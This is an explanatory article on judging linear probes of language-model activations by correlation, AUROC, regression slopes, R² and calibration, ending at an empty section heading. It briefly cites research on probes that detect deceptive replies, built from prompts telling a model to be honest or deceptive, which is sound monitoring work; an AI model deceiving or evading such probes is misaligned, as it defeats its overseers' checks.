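# How to judge a probe by the correlation, slope and calibration of its predictions

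## What does a probe output, and what is it compared with?

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of a case from the internal state of a larger neural network, which stays fixed while the probe is trained. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who fitted simple classifiers to the internal states of two image-recognition networks. Researchers now also build probes for language models, to predict whether a statement is true, whether a reply is deceptive, or whether the answer a model is about to give will be correct. The main case here is correctness, which is fairly easy to check and useful to predict. An operator who can tell in advance which questions a cheap model will get wrong can send only those to an expensive one.

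A probe outputs a number, and people judge the probe by comparing its numbers with the truth on cases not used in its training. Different ways of making that comparison often give conflicting results. For example, a probe can put cases in nearly the right order while its numbers are badly off as probabilities, or it can be right on average but give almost no information about any single case. Interpreting any of these measures requires knowing what the number represents and what it is compared with.

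### From activations to a single number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, usually thousands). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector with information from the surrounding text. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A model with L layers has L + 1 activations per token, counting the one before the first layer. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) recorded all L + 1 activations at the last token of each mathematics problem, before the model began its answer. They chose the last token because its activations can contain information from the whole problem.

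The best layer for a probe has to be found by testing. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in six language models and found that early layers predicted correctness poorly and that the best layer was usually in the second half of the model. The tokens also have to be chosen. A probe can use the last token, the average over many tokens (mean pooling) or a weighted average whose weights it learns (attention pooling). There is no safe default, because the research group EleutherAI found that mean pooling beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another.

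Some token positions must be excluded from a probe's input. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception data by preceding identical replies with an instruction that told the model it was an honest assistant or a deceptive one. They let the probe use only tokens from the reply. A probe with access to the instruction could have scored perfectly just by recognizing the word "deceptive".

Given an activation *h*, a linear probe multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

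*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

For an activation of only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights *w* = (0.3, 0.4, −0.2) and constant *b* = 0.1, the raw score is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The probe learns only *w* and *b*, and changing *b* moves all scores up or down by the same amount. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) leaves the constant out of its linear probes. This doesn't affect the order of the cases, but it can matter a good deal if the scores are used as numbers.

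### What a score of 0.2 means

The three most common linear probes use the same formula but calculate the weights differently, so the 0.2 means something different for each.

In logistic regression the score is a log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The sigmoid converts a score of 0 to a probability of 0.50, a score of 2 to 0.88, and the example's score of 0.2 to 0.55. Training looks for the weights that make the observed yes/no labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The output always has the form of a probability because the sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1, but this does not guarantee that 88% of the cases with an output of 0.88 are "yes".

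Least-squares regression predicts the label directly. If the label is a success rate, a score of 0.2 means a predicted success rate of 20%. Ridge regression is the version most studies use. It picks the *w* and *b* that minimise

Σ (*y* − *s*)² + α‖*w*‖²

where *y* is the label and α sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. As long as the penalty leaves *b* alone, the average prediction on the training data equals the average label there. On new data it need not.

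These predictions can also fall outside the range of the label. A ridge probe, for example, can predict a success rate of 1.1. Paganelli and colleagues clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a probe for the language level of learners' texts whose predictions were too far off the scale for clipping to be practical. Each layer's predictions were instead rescaled so that the lowest matched the bottom level and the highest matched the top one. Because this rescaling sets the range of the predictions, that range is no longer evidence about the probe.

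A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the activations of the questions that a model answered correctly, average those of the questions it got wrong, and take the line from the second average to the first as the direction *w*. The score is an activation's position along that line:

score(*h*) = (*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

with μ the point halfway between the two averages. The method is cheap: 160 examples already gave them a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. But the 0.2 is now a distance in activation space. It lies on the "correct" side of the midpoint, and whether it is a large distance or a trivial one depends on the network and the layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are explicit that they apply no sigmoid and that their method does not give probabilities by default. In Bajwa and Poesio's version,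 which does not subtract the midpoint, even zero has no particular meaning.

Calibration is not defined for such a score until someone fits a map from scores to labels, for instance with a one-variable logistic regression. The map's output is a prediction, which from here on means an output in the units of the label. Ridge probes produce predictions directly, and logistic probes produce them after the sigmoid.

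### What the label is

A yes/no label records one outcome, such as whether an answer was correct, while a graded label can take values between yes and no.

Graded labels arise naturally for language models because most of them pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Each question therefore has a success rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so Paganelli and colleagues estimate it as the share of five sampled answers that are correct, which means their labels can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues sample 50 answers per question for their smaller models and five for the larger one, where each answer takes more compute.

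A success rate estimated from five attempts is noisy. For a question with a true success rate of 0.5, the share correct has a standard deviation of about 0.22 with five attempts, against 0.07 with 50. Even a probe that output the exact success rate of every question would miss the five-attempt labels by a wide margin, so part of a probe's apparent error would be noise in the labels.

The yes/no kind also requires a choice of what counts as success. Lugoloobi and colleagues use several rules. They count a problem as solved if the model's single answer with randomness switched off is correct, if the most frequent of several answers is correct, or if at least one of several answers is correct. These targets can differ widely for the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of independent attempts. The most frequent of five answers will then be correct at least 68% of the time, and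 at least one of the five will be correct 99% of the time. A prediction of 0.60 is right for a single attempt, too low for the most frequent answer, and much too low for at least one correct answer.

A probe for correctness has to predict whether a particular model will answer a particular prompt correctly, because the label doesn't depend on the question alone. In the data of Paganelli and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the test problems in English but 14.5% of the same problems translated into Swahili.

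### Why the data come in three parts

An activation has thousands of numbers, and a probe has a weight for each. Researchers often have fewer labelled cases than that. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, had 458 training problems for one coding benchmark. With more weights than cases, plain least squares can generally reproduce every training label exactly, even if the labels were assigned at random. A good fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe will predict well on new cases, so researchers hold some data back for testing.

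Researchers hold back two parts of the data because they have to choose the layer, the token position and the size of the penalty as well as fit the weights. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tried all 36 layers of a forecasting model with three kinds of pooling at several positions, which makes hundreds of probes. The best-scoring probe among so many is partly best by luck, so its score on the data used to choose it is too high. Researchers therefore use the calibration part, which most papers call the validation set, to make these choices and to fit any map from raw scores to better predictions. They use the test part only for the final figures. Lugoloobi and colleagues state that they evaluate on the test part exactly once.

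Paganelli and colleagues split 3,000 problems into 2,100 for training, 450 for calibration and 450 for testing. They keep all ten language versions of a problem in the same set. If the Italian version were in the training set and the French one in the test set, the test would partly measure whether the probe could recognise a problem from its training data. They also use only the training set to compute the averages for standardising the activations.

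The size of a test set matters as well as its separation from the training data. One of Lugoloobi and colleagues' test sets, a 2025 mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so a single question changes any percentage calculated on it by more than three points.

### Calibration

A set of predictions is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same prediction, the average label equals that prediction. In symbols, with *Y* for the label and *P* for the prediction,

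E[*Y* | *P* = *p*] = *p* for every value *p* that occurs.

For yes/no labels, a probe is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being correct are correct. For graded labels, it is calibrated if the questions with a prediction of 0.70 have an average success rate of 0.70, even though some may have a rate of 0.40 and others 1.00.

Statisticians call this property auto-calibration to distinguish it from a much stronger one. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) uses plain "calibration" only for predictions that match the true expected value for practically every combination of features, and regards that as unattainable with finite, noisy data. Auto-calibration is attainable partly because it is a weak requirement. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a function that returns the overall average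 for every case satisfies it perfectly.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines auto-calibration for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution over the possible outcomes. It shows that many weaker definitions, which differ in general, are equivalent when the outcome is yes or no, because a single probability then fixes the whole distribution. A single predicted success rate does not fix the distribution of a graded label, because it doesn't specify how widely individual questions scatter around it. The probes discussed here output one number per case, so with graded labels "calibrated" can only mean right on average at each value of the prediction.

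A probe ranks questions well if it tends to give higher predictions to questions with higher success rates, whatever the predicted values are. It is well calibrated if questions that receive the same prediction have, on average, the success rate it predicts. A probe can have either property without the other.

### Four invented probes

In the following invented example, a language model answers 1,000 test questions. The label for each question is the model's true success rate, the fraction of its answers that would be correct if it tried the question infinitely many times, so the labels have no sampling noise. The success rates have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread around the mean) of 0.20.

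Four probes predict these success rates. Each probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and labels lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. Suppose that all four probes use the same raw score and differ only in how they convert it into a prediction, and that the average success rate rises linearly with that score. The last two columns give each probe's predictions for questions whose raw scores are one SD below and one SD above the average.

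| | Mean | SD | Score one SD below average | Score one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 0.50 | 0.20 | | |
| Probe A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Probe B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probe C | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Probe D | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

All four probes put the 1,000 questions in the same order, but they can predict different success rates for the same question. For one question, probe C predicts 0.54 and probe D predicts 0.77 from the same activation. Probe B's predictions have exactly the same mean and spread as the true success rates, but that alone doesn't make B the best of the four.

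## What does a high correlation or AUROC show?

Studies of probes usually report Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation or AUROC. All three measure how well a probe's scores separate cases with high labels from cases with low ones. None can distinguish probe A from probes B, C and D.

### The measures worked out on five questions

Suppose a probe predicts the success rates of five questions, and the language model then makes one attempt at each.

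| Question | Prediction | Success rate | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | correct |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | correct |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | correct |

Pearson's *r* is large when predictions and labels deviate from their averages in the same direction and in proportion. With *x* for the predictions, *y* for the labels, and *x̄* and *ȳ* for their averages,

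*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

The predictions and the success rates both average 0.5. The predictions deviate from that average by −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the success rates by −0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.12 + 0 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.22. The squared deviations add up to 0.20 for the predictions and 0.40 for the success rates, so *r* = 0.22 / √(0.20 × 0.40) = 0.78.

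Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks instead of values. Tied values share the average of the ranks they would occupy. If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a case's two ranks and *n* is the number of cases. The predictions have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the success rates 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. Four questions are off by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

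AUROC needs yes/no labels, such as the single attempts in the last column. It is the share of pairs, each made of one positive and one negative case, in which the positive case has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

Pairing each of the three correct attempts with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. Only question 2 (correct, 0.4) and question 3 (wrong, 0.5) are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of positive cases above the cut-off against the share of negative cases above it. The area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

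The example's *r*, ρ and AUROC are similar numbers, but AUROC is on a different scale. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, *r* and ρ will be near 0 and AUROC will be near 0.5. Doubling the AUROC and subtracting 1 puts it on the same −1 to 1 scale as the other two, where the example's 0.83 becomes 0.67.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that yes/no success is easier to predict than a success rate, because their probes' AUROCs for yes/no success are above 0.7 in most settings, while ρ for the success rate is only 0.40 to 0.64. For the model GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning effort, the AUROC is 0.78 and ρ is 0.58. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as ρ does, the AUROC becomes 0.56, so the apparent advantage disappears. The numbers therefore don't support the conclusion, although the comparison is rough, because a rescaled AUROC is not the same quantity as ρ and the two figures come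 from different sets of mathematics problems.

### Why probes A to D get the same values

If we multiply every prediction *x* by a positive constant *a* and add a constant *c*, the average becomes *ax̄* + *c*, so each deviation from the average becomes *a*(*x* − *x̄*). The numerator and denominator of *r* are both multiplied by *a*, which cancels, so *r* stays the same.

Spearman's ρ and AUROC are unchanged under a much wider class of conversions, the strictly increasing functions. Both measures use only the ranks of the predictions, and a strictly increasing function *g* preserves these because *g*(*x*₁) is greater than *g*(*x*₂) exactly when *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂, and ties remain ties.

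Probes A to D are shifted or rescaled versions of one another. Probe D's predictions are probe A's plus 0.15, and probe C's deviate from 0.50 by a third as much as probe A's. All four therefore have the same *r*, ρ and AUROC, except for slight differences that clipping can cause. Probe B's formula gives predictions above 1 for questions whose scores are more than 2.5 SDs above the average, and cutting these off at 1 turns different predictions into ties.

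The probes' shared *r* of 0.6 indicates how well they rank questions and limits how accurate their predictions can become. If scores and success rates both follow bell curves (more exactly, a joint normal distribution), the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen questions has the higher success rate about 70% of the time. Stretching or shifting the predictions cannot reduce their typical (root-mean-square) error below 0.20 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.16.

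The same probes look weaker if the labels are single attempts. With half of all attempts correct and bell-shaped scores,

AUROC = ½ + 2σ/√π

where σ is the SD of the average success rate that goes with each score. For probes A to D, σ is 0.12 and the AUROC is 0.64. A perfect probe, one that predicted every success rate exactly, would have a σ of 0.20 and still reach only 0.73, because a question with a success rate of 70% yields a wrong answer in 30% of attempts. An AUROC of 0.7 can therefore come from a mediocre probe or from a nearly perfect one, depending on how much of the outcome is chance.

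### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

A single extreme case can produce a high *r* by itself. This happens most easily with raw scores, which have no upper limit. Suppose five questions have these scores and success rates:

| Question | Raw score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.9 |

Pearson's *r* is 0.88 and Spearman's ρ is 0.10. Among the first four questions, higher scores go with lower success rates (*r* = −0.8). The high overall *r* comes entirely from question 5. You can see this in a scatter plot but not from *r* alone.

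The disagreement can also go the other way if a score saturates, or flattens out near a limit. For example, a probe might give raw scores of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 to questions with success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These points lie on a straight line, so *r* = 1. The sigmoid turns the scores into 0.50, 0.95, 0.998, 0.9999 and 0.99999. The order is unchanged, so ρ is still 1, but *r* falls to 0.76 because the last four predictions are almost equal. A reported *r* for a logistic probe is therefore ambiguous unless the study specifies whether it used the raw scores or the probabilities.

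### What the invariance is good for

Researchers can use a correlation to compare scores that have no common unit. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes for problem difficulty on 60 language models, with a separate probe for every layer and for several token positions near the end of the prompt. They compared the probes by Spearman's ρ, averaged over five splits of 500 problems. For competition mathematics problems rated by how human contestants did, the best probe reached 0.88, at layer 38 of a 70-billion-parameter model. For school-level problems rated by how other language models did, the best reached 0.58. This is a sound way to compare layers within one dataset, but the gap between the two datasets is harder to interpret because a correlation also depends on how much the test problems vary in difficulty.

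Difference-of-means probes have the same difficulty with units, because their scores are distances in activation space. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used AUROC to compare such directions across different kinds of vectors. An earlier study had found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from other sentences. Barenholtz built the same kind of direction from static word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of 300 numbers, by averaging them over each sentence without running it through a network. On held-out sentences from the main set, AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 for the language models and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the averaged word vectors. These results can be compared even though distances in the two spaces cannot, because AUROC depends only on the share of correctly ordered pairs.

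Order is also enough to decide which cases to look at first. If reviewers have time to check 50 of 1,000 answers, they can take the 50 with the lowest predictions, and probes A to D would all give them the same 50. Lugoloobi and colleagues report Spearman's ρ for success rates because sending questions to different models often depends on ranking the questions by difficulty. They report AUROC for yes/no success because it does not require a cut-off.

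### What it hides

Ranking questions for one model is easier than choosing between models. Suppose an operator has a cheap model and an expensive one, each with its own probe, and the expensive model's probe predicts 0.15 too high, as probe D does. For a question that both models answer correctly half the time, the probes might predict 0.50 and 0.65. The operator would then pay for the expensive model and gain nothing. The offset doesn't change the probe's ranking of questions, its correlation or its AUROC, so these measures would not reveal the error.

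Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the confidence that their forecasting model stated in words. The two ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the stated confidence was too high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time, while the probe's predictions stayed close to the observed frequencies.

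One remedy is to also report a measure that depends on the actual values. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports both Spearman's ρ and R² for ridge probes that predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean label. With the largest model they tested, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.36 for places within New York City.

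Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. As they added components, ρ rose much faster than R². So a few components were enough to put places roughly in order from south to north, but getting the latitudes right took many more. They take this as further evidence that the model represents space explicitly, and that the extra components are needed only to convert its internal coordinates into degrees.

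Gurnee and Tegmark also found an error that ρ did not show. They trained probes to predict the release dates of creative works, leaving out one type of work, such as books or films, and then tested the probes on that type. They measured the error for each work as the share of other works whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own prediction was. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the tested type raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271, but ρ remained high. They suggest that the probes had the wrong offset for the missing type because the types are unevenly spread over time.

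A probe can have a high R² without predicting much detail. When Barenholtz repeated the experiment on a smaller model from the same family, R² for latitude was again 0.88. But the correlation within countries, computed after subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true latitudes, was only 0.35. For historical figures' years of death, R² was 0.78 and the correlation within centuries was 0.12. The probes mostly captured which country a place was in and which century a person died in.

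### A correlation that stayed the same

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes for 27 concepts, using pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "accept" and "accepts" or "actor" and "actress". As a robustness check, they tested whether sparse autoencoders find the same concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each concept, they correlated the probe's raw score with the exponential of the best-matching feature's activation. The correlation they report therefore measures how closely a probe matches an autoencoder feature, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how well the probe predicts the labels.

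Choosing the best match also raises the correlation. For the concept that turns "he" into "his", Liu and colleagues had only four word pairs for choosing among 32,768 features. With so few words, some feature will correlate strongly with almost any score by chance. This concept has some of the highest correlations in the study, up to 0.995, while the averages over all 27 concepts are below 0.8.

In this check, Liu and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights by setting the parameter C in the programming library scikit-learn to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. The average correlation stayed stable, which they explain by saying that linear classifiers with this kind of penalty are usually robust to its strength. The correlation fell slightly when they made one class more common than the other or flipped some of the labels.

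The invariance of *r* offers a simpler explanation. A stronger penalty shrinks the weights, and if it shrank them all by the same factor, *r* would not change. In practice it also changes the direction of the weights somewhat, so the check is evidence that the direction stayed useful for this comparison, but not that the probabilities did. If the penalty shrinks every raw score tenfold, scores of 2 and −2 become 0.2 and −0.2, and the sigmoid gives 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.88 and 0.12, but the raw scores' correlation with any other variable doesn't change.

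## Which regression slope is meant, and what do slope and fit say?

Correlation and AUROC are each the same for probes A to D because neither depends on the units of the predictions. A regression slope does depend on those units, so it can distinguish probes that rank questions identically. But every set of predictions and labels has two regression slopes, and researchers have called each of them "the calibration slope". For a calibrated but imperfect probe, one slope is 1 and the other is below 1.

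### Two lines through the same points

Regressing labels on predictions means finding the straight line that best estimates a question's label from its prediction, where "best" means the smallest sum of squared errors. Regressing predictions on labels means the reverse: starting from a question's true success rate and estimating what the probe predicted for it. In both cases the slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one you start from. The variance is the squared SD. The covariance is the average product of the paired deviations, which equals *r* × SD(predictions) × SD(labels). This gives

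slope of labels on predictions = *r* × SD(labels) / SD(predictions)

slope of predictions on labels = *r* × SD(predictions) / SD(labels)

If you multiply the two slopes, the SDs cancel and *r*² remains.

In the five-question example used for Pearson's *r*, the products of paired deviations added up to 0.22. The squared deviations added up to 0.20 for the predictions and 0.40 for the success rates, which are the labels. The slope of labels on predictions is therefore 0.22/0.20 = 1.10, and the slope of predictions on labels is 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. Their product, 0.605, is the square of the correlation, which is about 0.78.

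For the four invented probes, *r* is 0.6 and the SD of the labels is 0.20:

| | SD of predictions | Slope of labels on predictions | Slope of predictions on labels | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Probe B | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Probe C | 0.04 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Probe D | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Probe A is calibrated, so questions for which it predicts 0.62 have an average success rate of 0.62. But its average prediction for questions with a true success rate of 0.70 is only 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.57. This is because the probe can't fully distinguish these questions from harder ones. It gives many of them the same prediction as some harder questions, and that prediction matches the average success rate of the whole group.

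### Predictions that are too extreme or too timid

If a probe is calibrated, the average label at each prediction equals that prediction, so the regression of labels on predictions has slope 1 and intercept 0.

A slope of labels on predictions below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For questions one SD above the average score, probe B predicts a success rate of 0.70, but the actual average is 0.62. The success rate rises by only 0.06 for each 0.10 rise in B's prediction. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough. Probe C, for example, predicts only 0.54 for the same questions.

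Overfitting typically pushes the slope of labels on predictions below 1. Suppose probe A had also learned accidental patterns in its training data, and that on new questions these added errors with an SD of 0.09, unrelated to the success rates. The SD of its predictions would rise from 0.12 to √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15, but their covariance with the labels would stay at 0.0144 because the added errors are unrelated to the labels. The slope of labels on predictions would fall from 1 to 0.0144/0.0225 = 0.64, and *r* from 0.60 to 0.48. The slope of predictions on labels would still be 0.0144/0.04 = 0.36, so anyone who checked only that slope would miss the overfitting.

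The slope has to be measured on data not used in training, because least squares makes it 1 on the training data. If it were anything else, rescaling and shifting the predictions would reduce the squared error. But that would only change the probe's weights and constant, so the result would still be a linear probe, and the trained probe already has the smallest squared error of any linear probe on that data.

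The same argument gives the slope of predictions on labels. When *r* × SD(labels) / SD(predictions) is 1, SD(predictions) equals *r* × SD(labels), so this slope is *r* × *r* = *r*². For least squares on its training data, this is also R². Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the same result for the best linear predictor in a whole population. Ridge regression, however, penalizes large weights, so its slope of labels on predictions is above 1 on the training data.

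### What the intercept adds

Probes A and D have the same two slopes, although D's predictions are 0.15 too high on average. A constant shift leaves both slopes unchanged, just as it does *r*. The intercept reveals it:

intercept = mean(labels) − slope × mean(predictions)

For the regression of labels on predictions, the intercept is 0 for probe A and 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15 for probe D.

Intercepts are easy to misread when the slope isn't 1. Probe B's intercept is 0.20 and probe C's is −1.0, yet both probes are right on average. The intercept is the label the line gives for a prediction of 0, and probe C never predicts close to 0. The difference between the mean prediction and the mean label is easier to interpret. It is 0.15 for probe D and 0 for the other three.

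In medicine, many researchers report the slope alone. Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, looked at 33 papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term "calibration slope" when testing a prediction model, and found that 17 reported no other measure of calibration. To show that the slope doesn't detect a constant error, they took a published rule that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home. Its slope in one test dataset was 1.015. They then added 30 mmHg to every prediction, which made the predictions too high for every patient, by between 4 and 60 mmHg, but left the slope at 1.015.

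They also used results from a model for deep-vein thrombosis, which other researchers had fitted on 11 of 12 datasets and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Over the 12 tests, the slope had almost no correlation (0.016) with whether the model predicted too many or too few cases overall, but its correlation with the c-statistic, which is the AUROC for yes/no outcomes, was 0.95. This may be because, by its formula, the slope rises and falls with *r* if the spread of the predictions stays about the same from one test set to the next. A low slope can therefore result from poor ranking of the new cases as well as from predictions that are too extreme.

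Stevens and Poppe trace the slope to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who proposed it for yes/no outcomes, on the log-odds scale, and described it as a measure of "spread". They would like to drop the name "calibration slope", which seems unlikely. Their more modest request, never to report the slope as the only measure of calibration, is easy to follow.

### Splitting the error into three parts

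The mean squared error of a probe combines its errors of level, spread and ranking. The average of any squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Applied to the difference between prediction and label, this gives

error = (difference of means)² + variance(predictions − labels)

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

variance(predictions − labels) = SD(predictions)² + SD(labels)² − 2*r* × SD(predictions) × SD(labels)

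Completing the square turns the whole expression into

error = (difference of means)² + (SD(predictions) − *r* × SD(labels))² + (1 − *r*²) × variance(labels)

Shifting the predictions can remove the first term, and rescaling them can remove the second. The third depends only on *r* and the labels, so no shift or rescaling changes it. The second term is zero exactly when the slope of labels on predictions is 1. The best spread of the predictions is therefore *r* times the spread of the labels, which is 0.12 here. A probe that matches the spread of the labels, as probe B does, makes larger errors than necessary.

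| | Error from means | Error from spread | Remaining error | Total | R² | *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0 | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Probe B | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0256 | 0.0320 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Probe C | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0256 | 0.0320 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Probe D | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0481 | −0.20 | 0.36 |

R² compares each probe's total squared error with the squared error of predicting the mean label, 0.50, for every question. That baseline error equals the variance of the labels, 0.04. Probe D's error is larger than the baseline, even though D ranks the questions as well as A does.

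Probes B and C have the same error, but one exaggerates differences between questions and the other understates them. You need the slope as well as R² to tell which has happened.

### Two quantities called R²

Dividing the error formula by the variance of the labels and subtracting the result from 1 gives

R² = *r*² − (SD(predictions)/SD(labels) − *r*)² − (difference of means / SD(labels))²

For probe B, this is 0.36 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.20. Meteorologists have long used this split. climpred, a software package for evaluating climate forecasts, offers it as a skill score and cites a 1988 article by Allan Murphy. The package also has separate functions for the two penalties. Its documentation gives the score's range as minus infinity to 1.

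Many researchers also write "R²" for the squared correlation, *r*², which can't be negative and is 0.36 for all four probes. The error-based R² equals *r*² for least squares on its training data, which is probably why they share a name. On new data it is at most *r*² and usually smaller. If you plot predictions against labels and have software fit a line, the "R²" next to the line is the squared correlation. It measures how well the predictions would do if you first corrected their mean and spread using the labels of those same cases.

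An error-based R² sets a lower limit for the correlation, but R² itself can be arbitrarily low even when the correlation is high. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example with graded labels. The researchers compute a vector for a concept such as "bread", add it to the activations of the language model Gemma3-27B, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They do this 100 times for each of 500 concepts. A concept's detection rate is the share of trials in which the model reports an injected thought. The rates average 38.2% and range from 0% to 100%.

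A ridge probe then predicts each concept's detection rate from the 5,376 numbers in its vector. The researchers split the concepts into five parts and predict each part with a probe trained on the other four, choosing the penalty by a further split within those four. The cross-validated R² is 0.444. If this R² is calculated from the prediction errors, as is usual in cross-validation, the squared error is 56% of what it would be if they always predicted the mean. The typical error is then about 0.75 SDs of the detection rates, and the correlation between predicted and actual rates is at least about 0.67.

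If the probe is also calibrated, its slope of predictions on labels is 0.444 too. The average prediction would then be roughly 66% for concepts that the model always detects and roughly 21% for concepts it never detects. These gaps at the extremes are unavoidable for a calibrated probe with this R², even though they look like serious errors.

The R² of 0.444 is for the ridge predictions. After the cross-validation, the researchers fit the probe again on all 500 concepts and scale its direction to length 1. A concept's position along this direction is a unitless score, so it has no error-based R² until someone fits a map from it to detection rates.

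### R² after fitting a map

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, had to fit such a map because their scores have no units. They study image models with "passive probes", random directions they choose once and never train. A probe's score is an activation's position along one of these directions. The label is a case's difficulty, measured by the fully trained model's error on it.

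To turn scores into predictions, they sort the cases in a calibration set by score and split them into 20 equal-sized bins. The prediction for a test case is the average label in the bin its score falls into. They then calculate R² from the errors of these predictions.

For a model that classifies images into 100 categories, the squared correlation between score and difficulty averages 0.0019 at the start of training and 0.0023 at the end. The R² after binning is −0.0011 at the start and −0.0002 at the end. A squared correlation can't be negative, but the R² values fall below zero because the 20 bin averages contain noise. With 5,000 calibration images, each average comes from 250 cases, and its noise lowers R² by about 1/250 = 0.004, which is more than such weak scores can raise it. The negative R² therefore better describes how useful these scores are as predictors.

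The order reverses for a second task, in which a model estimates the direction that surfaces face in pictures of rooms. At the end of training, *r*² is 0.026 and R² is 0.064. R² can't exceed *r*² when both describe the same predictions, but here *r*² describes the raw scores and R² describes the bin averages. Bin averages can follow a curve, but *r* measures only how well the points fit a straight line, so the gap is evidence that the relationship between score and difficulty is curved.

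Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also train ordinary ridge probes to predict difficulty and pass their output through the same 20 bins. For image classification at the end of training, the squared correlation and the R² are both 0.189. The binning makes the comparison with the passive probes fair, but it also corrects any errors in the ridge probes' own numbers. If someone binned the outputs of probes A to D with enough calibration cases, all four would get an R² close to 0.36, and the result would no longer show that D is 0.15 too high. An R² computed after binning therefore describes the score and the map together, and is not evidence that the probe's original outputs were accurate.

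### A slope of 1 with wrong predictions

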